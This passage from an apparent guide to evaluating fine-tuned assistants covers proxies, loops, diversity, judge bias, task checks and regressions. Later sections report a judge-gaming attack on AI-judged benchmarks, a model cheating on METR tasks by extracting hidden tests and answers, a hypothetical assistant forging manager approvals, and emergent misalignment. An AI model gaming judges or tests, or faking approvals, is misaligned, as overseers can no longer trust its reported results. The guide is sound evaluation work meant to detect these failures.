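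These results cover only mathematics and one reinforcement-learning algorithm. The correlations also leave out a third model, Qwen3-4B, because its final score was much the same after most kinds of supervised training, and no predictor can rank models well when their final results hardly differ. For that model, supervised training sometimes raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it.

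Whether a metric is a proxy depends on the decision it informs. If the shop plans to release its assistant straight after supervised fine-tuning, success on realistic customer requests is close to the outcome it cares about. The same success rate is only a proxy for the result of the next stage if the shop plans further training. O'Neill and colleagues saw validation loss rise after about two epochs while judged quality held steady or improved. The evidence from Kang and colleagues suggests that the shop might reasonably release such a model but should hesitate to start reinforcement learning from it.

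### When a proxy can rank runs

These studies support using validation loss to rank runs that share a base model, training data, held-out examples and training method. The support is strongest when the held-out replies are good, come from the kind of conversation the model will face, and meet the final judge's standard. Loss becomes less reliable the more the final test differs from the held-out text, as it probably did in the GSM8K experiment. A ranking that works across learning rates may fail across optimizers or numbers of epochs, so the shop should check it separately for each kind of change.

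A benchmark score can narrow a long list of reward models, particularly for best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, it can help rule out weak ones if the remaining models share the policy's lineage and their training prompts resemble the ones in use. Choosing among the remaining few requires a trial run. If developers have been tuning their models to a benchmark, its old correlation with results may no longer hold.

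Before ranking the runs, the shop should read some answers from each one, because endless or empty answers can rule out a run whatever its loss. It should also ignore gaps between runs that are no larger than the gap it gets by repeating one run with another random seed.

The shop can test its own proxy by taking ten runs with a wide range of losses, having each answer the same few hundred messages, and calculating the rank correlation between loss and success rate. With only ten runs, a correlation of 0.8 in the expected direction would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. A result like that would justify using loss to discard the worst half of later runs, but not to pick the best of the rest.

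These findings don't justify comparing a candidate with the incumbent by proxy alone. The incumbent often comes from a different base model, an older dataset or a different training method, and the studies found proxies least reliable for comparing models that differ in these ways. Validation loss can help the shop choose which new run to test, but the shop then has to compare that run's answers with the incumbent's.

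## Testing the candidate's own outputs: collapse, output shape and task success

When the shop runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same messages, it should use the live system's settings, including its *temperature*. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, its answer to the same message varies between attempts, so some tests need several answers per message.

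### Loops, endless answers and empty answers

A collapsed assistant may repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit, or it may send nothing. The serving software usually records whether an answer ended by itself or hit the limit, so the shop can count the answers that were cut off as easily as the empty ones. If many answers hit the limit, it may just be too low for the task, and someone should read a few of them to find out.

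A good average score can hide these failures if nobody grades the broken answers. O'Neill and colleagues excluded four checkpoints for endless answers. All four had trained on the docs data with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and the judge failed on more than 20% of their replies. O'Neill and colleagues recommend the same learning rate for LoRA because of its validation loss.

Leaving out such checkpoints is reasonable in a study of how well loss ranks working models, but a developer choosing a model has to count each endless reply as a failure. Suppose 40 of the shop's 200 test replies never end, and 144 of the other 160 are good. The candidate succeeds on 72% of messages, but averaging only the 160 graded replies would give 90%.

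Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can reach the token limit while still working. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with a limit of about 32,000 tokens for each programming task. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the attempts reached the limit before starting an answer. Models prone to this failure could do about as well with reasoning switched off, because they then at least produced an answer. A low score can therefore come from unfinished attempts, so the shop should report the share of finished answers next to the success rate.

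Most of these failures are loops. Twist and colleagues found one in 94% of the attempts that ran out of budget, and in *SEER* (2025) loops also caused most of the truncated answers from the untreated model. There are two practical ways to detect a loop:

- Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, look for repeated n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. They count an answer as looping if some 30-gram appears at least 20 times.
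- Twist and colleagues take the last 64 characters of the reasoning, find the nearest earlier copy, and follow the repeating pattern backwards until it breaks. They count a loop only if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

The high thresholds keep ordinary repetition, such as the same disclaimer under each item in an order, from counting as a loop. Neither method catches a model that keeps making the same point in different words. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that did this for some time before it began repeating one sentence, and a detector would have flagged only the repeated sentence.

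Fine-tuning can cause loops. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, which is called distillation. Pipis and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers to problems from a school mathematics contest under greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B, which wrote its training answers, looped in 4%.

Part of their explanation is that some steps are harder to learn than others. Suppose that at some point the larger model makes progress 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Five different steps would make progress, all equally common in the training data, and the small model hasn't learned to predict which one fits the problem. At best, it gives each of them a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. Under greedy decoding it then restates the fact, reaches much the same choice, and restates it again. These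 probabilities give the lowest loss the model can reach without learning to tell the five steps apart, so the loop would not show up in the loss log.

A higher temperature breaks most loops, but in the same experiments it did not fix the underlying errors, and the small models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B. The shop should therefore test at its live temperature, to see what customers will see, and again at temperature zero. A candidate that loops far more than the incumbent at zero has probably learned its task less well. Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their models might well have run out of budget less often at a higher temperature.

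Developers can also discourage loops by penalising repeated text during generation. However, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that DRY, a widely used penalty, lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 points. It also found loops inside tool calls and structured data, where someone reading only the final replies would not see them. If only the candidate runs with a penalty, a comparison with the incumbent will mix the effect of fine-tuning with that of the penalty.

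The measured rate of looping also depends on the choice of test messages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model looped on 51% of the hardest contest problems and 13% of the easiest. A test of simple questions about opening hours could miss a loop that appears when a customer asks about three orders at once.

### Loss of variety

A model can finish every answer and still say nearly the same thing each time. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that language models' answers varied less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Variety fell both among repeated answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts. The shop would need to test for both, because repeated samples for a single message can't show whether different customers all get the same reply.

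More recent research shows that the training data matter as well as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. They had each version write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. To measure variety, they used another model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then calculated the average distance between vectors.

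The Think series of checkpoints was trained on worked solutions written by only two other models. It lost 62% of the original variety during supervised fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. The Instruct series, trained on more varied data, was 38% below the original after supervised fine-tuning and lost a further 23% during DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Since the two series had the same kinds of training in the same order, the difference in timing probably comes from the data, although the Instruct series also began from a Think checkpoint. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety but were much less accurate.

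A second measure, the Vendi score, is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of different answers. Compute the similarity of every pair among $K$ answers, put the results in a matrix, divide by $K$, and call its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Then

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all the answers mean the same and $K$ if no two have anything in common. If 12 of 16 answers are identical and the other four all give a second, completely different answer, the score is 1.75. Olmo 3's average score fell from about 3.4 before this training to about 1.8 after it.

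Counting distinct words or n-grams is simpler, but it can be misleading. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the original model and the finished Think model, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the finished model was telling much the same story in different words. A judge still preferred its stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, so a developer who relied on win rate would have seen only an improvement.

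For tasks with a right answer, the developer can compare pass@1 with pass@$k$. Kang and colleagues used pass@$k$ to predict the results of later training, but it also shows whether repeated attempts solve more problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the finished Think model solved 87.7% at the first attempt and the Instruct model 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. If a candidate gains on pass@1 and loses on pass@16, its attempts have become more alike. That loss may not matter to a shop that sends each customer a single reply. On questions with only two or three possible answers, a high pass@16 can come from guessing.

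A developer sometimes wants variety to fall. If the incumbent gives four different refund deadlines and the candidate always gives the right one, the candidate is better. Karouzos and colleagues separated this kind of loss from real narrowing among correct answers by measuring variety once among all answers and once among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the lost variety remained among correct answers, so nearly all of the loss came from removing mistakes. The share that remained was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of precise instructions.

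Narrowing can also make a model repeat the same error. All the models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, when the researchers took the most frequent of 16 answers instead of a single greedy one. The shop's candidate will look very consistent if it always gives the same wrong deadline.

These percentages come from one family of models and compare fine-tuned models with one that had not been fine-tuned. The researchers also ran every model at temperature 0.6, although the original model's developers recommend 1.0. The shop's current assistant has also been fine-tuned, so the useful comparison is between it and the candidate on the same messages, with correct and incorrect replies counted separately.

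### Length, formatting and tone

Suppose the candidate passes these tests and wins 60% of 500 comparisons with the incumbent. The shop then splits the comparisons by length.

| | Pairs | Candidate wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's reply is longer | 400 | 272 | 68% |
| Candidate's reply is shorter | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| All | 500 | 300 | 60% |

The table would look much like this if the two models' replies were equally good and the judge picked the longer one about 70% of the time. The candidate would win about 70% of the pairs in which it wrote more and about 30% of the others, and would come out ahead overall only because it usually writes more.

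A small model makes the comparison more exact. Let $p$ be the candidate's chance of winning, and let $s$ be $+1$ when its reply is longer and $-1$ when it is shorter:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,s$$

The two win rates in the table give $a=-0.10$ and $b=0.85$. Setting $s$ to zero removes the length term and leaves a win rate of 48%, slightly below even.

A real improvement could also produce the numbers in the table, so they do not prove that the candidate is gaming the judge. The incumbent may have been too brief, and the 400 longer replies may contain the return address or the next step that customers needed. In the other 100 cases, the candidate may have left something out. The two groups also contain different messages, because the length of the candidate's reply determined which group each message fell into.

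The shop can have an editor shorten a sample of the candidate's longer replies to the length of the incumbent's without removing any facts, then have the judge compare them again. If the candidate's advantage disappears, the judge was rewarding length. Staff can also mark whether the extra sentences told the customer anything useful.

*Length-controlled* win rates apply the same kind of correction automatically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced them for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares answers to 805 instructions. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the method fits a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then removes the effect of length. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, from 0.93 to 0.98.

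But the correction can also remove a real advantage. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested three styles of answer from GPT-4 and compared the automatic results with human judgments.

| Style of answer | Human win rate | Judge's win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

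In all three cases the uncorrected figure was closer to the human one. The correction can still improve the correlation across the whole leaderboard, because a method can rank many models well and still misjudge a change of style within one model. People may also favour longer answers than they need, so the human figures may have a length bias too. The paper proposes a rival method, which compares answers of similar length, so the researchers had a reason to look for cases where the existing one fails. The shop should report both win rates and investigate when they disagree.

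Formatting can matter more than length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five language-model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and bulleted lists. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and the bias appeared in models from three companies. The shop can check for it by removing the markdown from both sets of answers and repeating the comparison. If its chat window displays plain text, it should remove the markdown anyway, because customers would see the asterisks.

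Tone affects judges in a similar way. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that language models sometimes prefer an eloquent answer to a more accurate one. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested for such biases in seven language models and eight *typed decision models*, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%.

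A shop might reasonably mark down an angry reply, so not every such change of verdict is a mistake. The shop should decide in advance whether tone counts. Padding can help or hurt an answer, because one judge may find the longer version thorough and another may find it long-winded. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added padding sometimes to the better answer and sometimes to the worse one.

Developers learned to run each comparison in both orders because the order of the two answers used to affect a judge's verdict. This precaution now matters less. Lukassen and colleagues found that the language models of 2026 hardly change their verdict when the answers are swapped, and *Judging the Judges* also found the effect negligible. However, all eight typed decision models still changed verdicts with the order, so developers who use one to save money should keep running both orders.

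The shop can measure its own judge's biases with a method from the same paper. It sends each pair to the judge twice unchanged and once with an edit that should not matter, such as a warmer closing line. If the judge changes its verdict on 3% of the unchanged pairs and 15% of the edited ones, the excess is 12 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call the judge biased when the lower end of the confidence interval for the excess is above 5 points.

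A *template* is a fixed opening, layout or closing that the candidate puts on every reply. The shop looks for templates by counting how many replies share their first ten words or their last sentence, and comparing the count with the incumbent's. A shared greeting is harmless and may be in the style guide, but a shared middle paragraph suggests that the candidate is not responding to what the customer wrote.

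An extreme version of the template once reached the top of the leaderboards. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "model" that returned the same irrelevant text for every instruction. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified model had 57.5%, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The text was built to make the judge misread the prompt that presented the two answers.

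Fixed texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The experiment was a deliberate attack on GPT-4 judges of the time, so it doesn't show that a normal training run would find a winning text. But it does show that a model can reach a very high win rate without any useful content. Correcting for length doesn't prevent this, because the winning text was short and its win rate was lower before the correction, at 76.9%. Zheng and colleagues' text would have failed the simplest check for collapse, because anyone who read two of the replies side by side would have seen that they were identical.

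### Checking the result of a task

To check whether a refund went through, the shop prepares a copy of its order database for each test conversation and writes down what the copy should contain at the end. After the conversation, a program compares the copy with the expected contents. For a refund of £30, there should be one new entry for £30 on the right order and no other change. A program that checks only for the refund would miss a second payment or an altered address.

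Software developers have tested language models this way for years by running the code the models write, and they have found that the tests themselves are often wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in open-source Python programs. The model reads a description of each fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts.

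The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems they examined. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required one way of writing the solution. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description did not specify. Because the engineers picked problems that o3 often failed, the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower. They found about 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the full set of 500 is flawed.

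OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. A model that has memorized the expected function name will pass a narrow test that a better coding model fails. The shop faces the same risk if its test conversations come from the 4,500 it used to train the candidate.

Tests can also be too lenient. In March, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked how much of the code that passes SWE-bench Verified would be acceptable in practice. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for three projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

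To allow for differences of opinion, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval, for example, would score 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for style, and others because the change broke something else or did not fix the fault.

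METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a change after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The faults to be fixed were small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. METR also had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected work for only one fault in 27. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect more faulty tests.

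In a later review of coding evaluations, OpenAI explains that tests written alongside a particular change are often too strict because their authors wanted to check that change, not every valid solution. The shop could make the same mistake by treating whatever its human agent did as the only correct result. If the agent gave store credit and the policy also allows a refund, the checking program should accept both. Before using the program, the shop should run it on several conversations that experienced staff consider correct and several with deliberate errors, and fix it wherever it rejects a good result or accepts a bad one.

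### How the candidate reached the result

A model may also produce the right database entry by a method that the shop would never allow. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts such behaviour as cheating, and detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

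The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It normally counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The figure may also be too high, because undetected cheating still counts as success. METR adds that the wording of the task and the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

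The same choice can change the result of the shop's comparison. Suppose the candidate handles 100 refund requests, completing 55 properly and failing 25. In the other 20, it reaches the correct balance by marking the request as approved by a manager who never saw it. Its success rate is 55% if those 20 count as failures, 75% if they count as successes and 69% if the shop leaves them out. If the incumbent completes 65 of 100 properly and takes no shortcuts, the candidate is worse by the first figure and better by the other two.

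The first figure is the right one for the decision, since the shop would not accept a forged approval from a human agent either. Leaving out the 20 requests would be misleading, because a model is likely to take shortcuts on the harder requests, and removing those requests makes the test easier. METR had a similar problem when discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

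Someone has to check the candidate's actions as well as the final database to find the shortcuts. A program can check every conversation for forbidden steps, such as an approval without a manager's login, but it will find only the shortcuts its author thought of. Staff should also read every tool call in a sample of successes, particularly on requests that the incumbent usually fails. The expected results must be stored where the candidate can't read them, and the candidate's instructions should state which steps need a person's approval.

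## Testing protected tasks for regressions

A candidate can score higher than the incumbent on average and still fail at things the incumbent did well. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*FlipGuard*, 2024) found an example with the open model Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned it on good answers, then trained it further on the UltraFeedback preference data, once with PPO and once with DPO. They tested all three versions on six public benchmarks.

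| Benchmark | Before preference training | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 74.15 | 76.83 | 76.27 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 60.99 | 59.89 | 55.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.02 | 51.48 | 63.90 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 62.47 | 63.35 | 72.71 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 39.87 | 34.57 | 5.45 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 78.30 | 78.06 | 77.66 |
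| Average | 60.47 | 60.70 | 58.58 |

After PPO the average was slightly higher, but the model had lost 5.3 points on GSM8K. After DPO it could solve hardly any of these problems, but its average fell by only 1.9 points because large gains on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag made up for most of the loss.

The average gives a point on common misconceptions the same weight as a point on arithmetic. Arithmetic matters far more to a shop whose assistant calculates partial refunds, so the shop needs a separate score for each protected task.

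### Counting negative flips

The score for a single task can also hide losses, because new successes offset new failures. A *negative flip* is an item that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the incumbent gets 800 of 1,000 test items right, and the candidate fails 60 of those but gets 50 of the other 200 right. The candidate's accuracy is 79%, only one point lower, although 110 results have changed. If it had gained 90 items instead of 50, its accuracy would have been three points higher than the incumbent's, despite the same 60 losses.

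Two different figures go by the name "negative flip rate". Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers, divide the negative flips by all items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the items that the old model got right. For the shop, these rates are

$$\frac{60}{1000}=6\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{60}{800}=7.5\%$$

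The gap between the two rates grows as the incumbent gets less accurate. If the incumbent had got only 400 items right, the same 60 losses would give rates of 6% and 15%. Sheng and Lu's version suits protected tasks better because it estimates how often something that worked before will stop working.

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate over all items by the rate expected if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The incumbent is right on 80% of the shop's items and the candidate is wrong on 21%, so unrelated mistakes would produce $0.80\times0.21=16.8\%$ negative flips. The actual rate of 6% is 36% of that.

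Sheng and Lu counted flips in six updates from one open model to another, using six benchmarks. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The table shows five of the updates on two benchmarks. Sheng and Lu treat the sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model is much stronger.

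| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: correct answers lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

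Even the updates with the largest accuracy gains on MMLU-Pro lost about a quarter of the old model's correct answers. MMLU-Pro has hard multiple-choice questions, and the models had to answer without writing out their working. The old models got only 28% to 42% right, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Guessing rarely works on GSM8K, and most updates lost far fewer correct answers there. The exception was Mistral, which lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers even though its accuracy rose by 12.7 points.

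These updates are all new public releases, and some change the model's architecture or size. A light fine-tune of the incumbent may well flip fewer answers.

### Longer training on one task

O'Neill and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on one task affects a model's other abilities. They used the models, customer tasks and training methods from their study of validation loss, and added a smaller Qwen model. This time they trained on the 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, with a separate run and a full learning-rate schedule for each number of epochs.

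Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every setting. It then rose, and by the eighth epoch it was 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks. However, the judged score on the trained task held steady or rose through all eight epochs. A developer with only these two metrics could justify training for either two epochs or eight.

A third measurement, IFEval, favours the shorter run. It uses prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and the score is the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction. The score fell with more epochs in about half the settings. With full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support task, it fell from 0.78 before fine-tuning to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. The eight-epoch model would have passed a test of customer support despite this drop.

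In that setting, most of the loss came after the second epoch. Across all settings, though, O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the loss to fine-tuning the model at all, so stopping at two epochs limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. LoRA lost about as much as full fine-tuning, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged.

Other changes to training affected instruction-following but barely changed validation loss or task scores. In one eight-epoch run on the support task, O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it over time. Validation loss was almost the same, at 0.13 against 0.14 with the lowered rate, but IFEval was 0.15 against 0.39. In their comparison of optimizers, Muon and AdamW models had nearly equal task scores, but the Muon models scored higher on IFEval for all four tasks, by 0.09 on average. Each result comes from very few runs,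 but they still give the shop a reason to test instruction-following whenever it changes its training method, even if the support score stays the same.

Larger training sets did not prevent regressions from repeated passes. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, IFEval scores were lower after four epochs than after one in 10 of 12 settings, by an average of 0.15, though each score comes from only 50 prompts. Fresh examples lowered validation loss more than repeating old ones did, so a team with unused conversations should add those before adding epochs.

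O'Neill and colleagues also tested every eight-epoch model on the three customer tasks it had not trained on. The table gives the changes from the untuned model, averaged over five combinations of model and training method.

| Test | Change in judged score |
|---|---|
| The trained task: docs, support or security | +0.32 to +0.66 |
| The trained task: leasing | Barely any gain |
| Any other customer task | −0.05 to −0.44 |

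Training on one task lowered the score on every other task. The largest losses were on leasing, which the untuned models already did well. Shorter training would probably have done less harm. A company that runs a separate model for each task may not mind such losses, but a shop that fine-tunes its only assistant on refund conversations could make it worse at taking orders.

A technical failure can look like forgetting. When O'Neill and colleagues repeated the cross-task tests with more training data, they withheld the results because several output files were mostly server timeouts. If the shop's software records a timeout as a wrong answer, a slow server will look like a regression.

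### Choosing what to protect

The shop can start with what people use the incumbent for now. Its logs show the common requests, and its staff know which rare mistakes do serious harm, such as giving out another customer's address. The list of protected tasks should include output that other software reads. If the warehouse system can only read order numbers in a fixed format, a more readable layout could stop deliveries. Tasks that the incumbent fails half the time should be listed as things to improve instead, because there is little performance to protect.

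General instruction-following needs its own tests because the shop will change its instructions after release. In December it may tell the assistant to mention the last posting date and keep replies under 80 words. A model that has learned to imitate one kind of reply may ignore both requests. The shop can test for this by writing a hundred similar instructions and using a program to check whether the replies follow them. It should leave these instructions out of the training data.

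Tests of refusals should check whether the model still refuses what it must and whether it has started refusing harmless requests. Experiments on likelihood displacement showed that a model can lose refusals even when training favours them. Zhu and colleagues describe a model that stopped giving direct answers about the toughest questions in the world after preference training. The shop can pair each request that the assistant must refuse with a similar one that it should accept. For example, if a candidate refuses to give a customer either another customer's address or their own, it has regressed.

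*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It matters if the shop passes uncertain cases to a human. Suppose each model answers 400 questions with about 90% confidence, so no human checks them. If the incumbent is right on 90% of these and the candidate on 75%, then 100 customers get a wrong answer instead of 40. The candidate may still have the same overall accuracy if it does better on the questions it is less sure about. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*,

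$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

where the $N$ answers are sorted into bands by confidence, and $n_b$, $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the number of answers, the accuracy and the average confidence in band $b$. If the shop hands over cases below a fixed threshold, it should also look at the bands near that threshold.

Some tests should cover areas unrelated to the training data, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour elsewhere, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model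 never did. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. These experiments used deliberately harmful training data, and Betley and colleagues selected the questions behind the 20% figure. A few outdated refund deadlines in the shop's data are a much milder fault, but a test suite made only of customer requests would have missed the effect in these experiments.

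A small set of open questions about unrelated subjects is enough to start with, provided the fine-tuned model answers each one many times. If a fifth of its answers are harmful, there is a 17% chance that eight answers will all look normal. If 1% are harmful, testers need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

### Real losses and noise

At a temperature above zero, a model will sometimes fail an item it passed a minute earlier. If it gets item $i$ right with probability $p_i$, two runs of the same model will show a negative flip on that item with probability $p_i(1-p_i)$. Suppose the incumbent always passes 700 of the shop's 1,000 items, always fails 100, and passes each of the other 200 half the time. It gets 800 right on average. If the shop compares one run of the incumbent with another, it should expect

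$$200\times0.5\times0.5=50$$

negative flips, and the same number of positive ones. Most of the candidate's 60 losses could therefore be noise, and so could all 50 of its gains.

The shop can measure its noise level by running the incumbent twice with the live settings and the same judge. If the candidate produces many more negative flips than appear between those two runs, the excess needs an explanation.

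To find out which items have really got worse, the shop has to run both models several times on each one. If the incumbent passes an item ten times out of ten and the candidate never does, the loss is almost certainly real, since an item with even odds would show that pattern about once in a million attempts. Sheng and Lu cite a 2026 paper by Cacioli that applies a *reliable change index* to repeated samples. Such an index divides a change by the typical size of a change due to noise. For pass rates $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ over $n$ runs each, a simple version is

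$$z=\frac{q_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{q_{\text{old}}(1-q_{\text{old}})+q_{\text{new}}(1-q_{\text{new}})}{n}}}$$

With ten runs, a drop from six passes to four gives $z=-0.9$, which is unremarkable. A drop from nine to three gives $-3.5$. The formula is only approximate for so few runs, and it fails when both rates are exactly 0 or 1. In a large test set some big drops will occur by chance, so the shop should rerun the suspicious items before anyone tries to fix them.

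The way the shop picks its protected items can also create false losses. Suppose it keeps the 800 items that the incumbent passed in one run. If the incumbent had only a 50% chance of passing about 100 of them, it will fail about 50 of those next time. It would then have a negative flip rate of 6.25% against its own earlier results, not far below the candidate's 7.5%. The shop should run the incumbent again after choosing the items and compare the candidate with the new run.

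At temperature zero, sampling adds little noise, but training is still partly random. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each model was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of all images with no change in accuracy.

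The shop can measure this effect by retraining the incumbent's recipe with a new random seed. Unlike sampling noise, these flips persist after release, so the affected customers would keep getting worse answers. But they are not evidence against the candidate's new data or method, because retraining the old recipe would also have caused losses. If the candidate flips 9% of items and retraining flips 5%, another seed is unlikely to fix the problem.

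When a task is scored on a continuous scale, testing for regressions requires a threshold for how large a drop counts. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries from fine-tuned versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The average score rose from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Many of those drops may be too small for a reader to notice. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this problem by ignoring changes of less than 0.1 in a reward model's score.

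The choice of judge can change the result even more. For the same DPO model on UltraFeedback, Zhu and colleagues found that 55.9% of answers had got worse according to a reward model, 39.9% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 24.1% according to Llama 3 70B. Flip rates are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge. Where a program can check the outcome, as with a refund, the shop should use the program instead of a judge.

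### Predicting losses without running the tests

A full set of protected tests takes time, so a number that predicted losses during training would be useful. One proposal is the KL divergence of the candidate from the incumbent, averaged over the incumbent's own answers:

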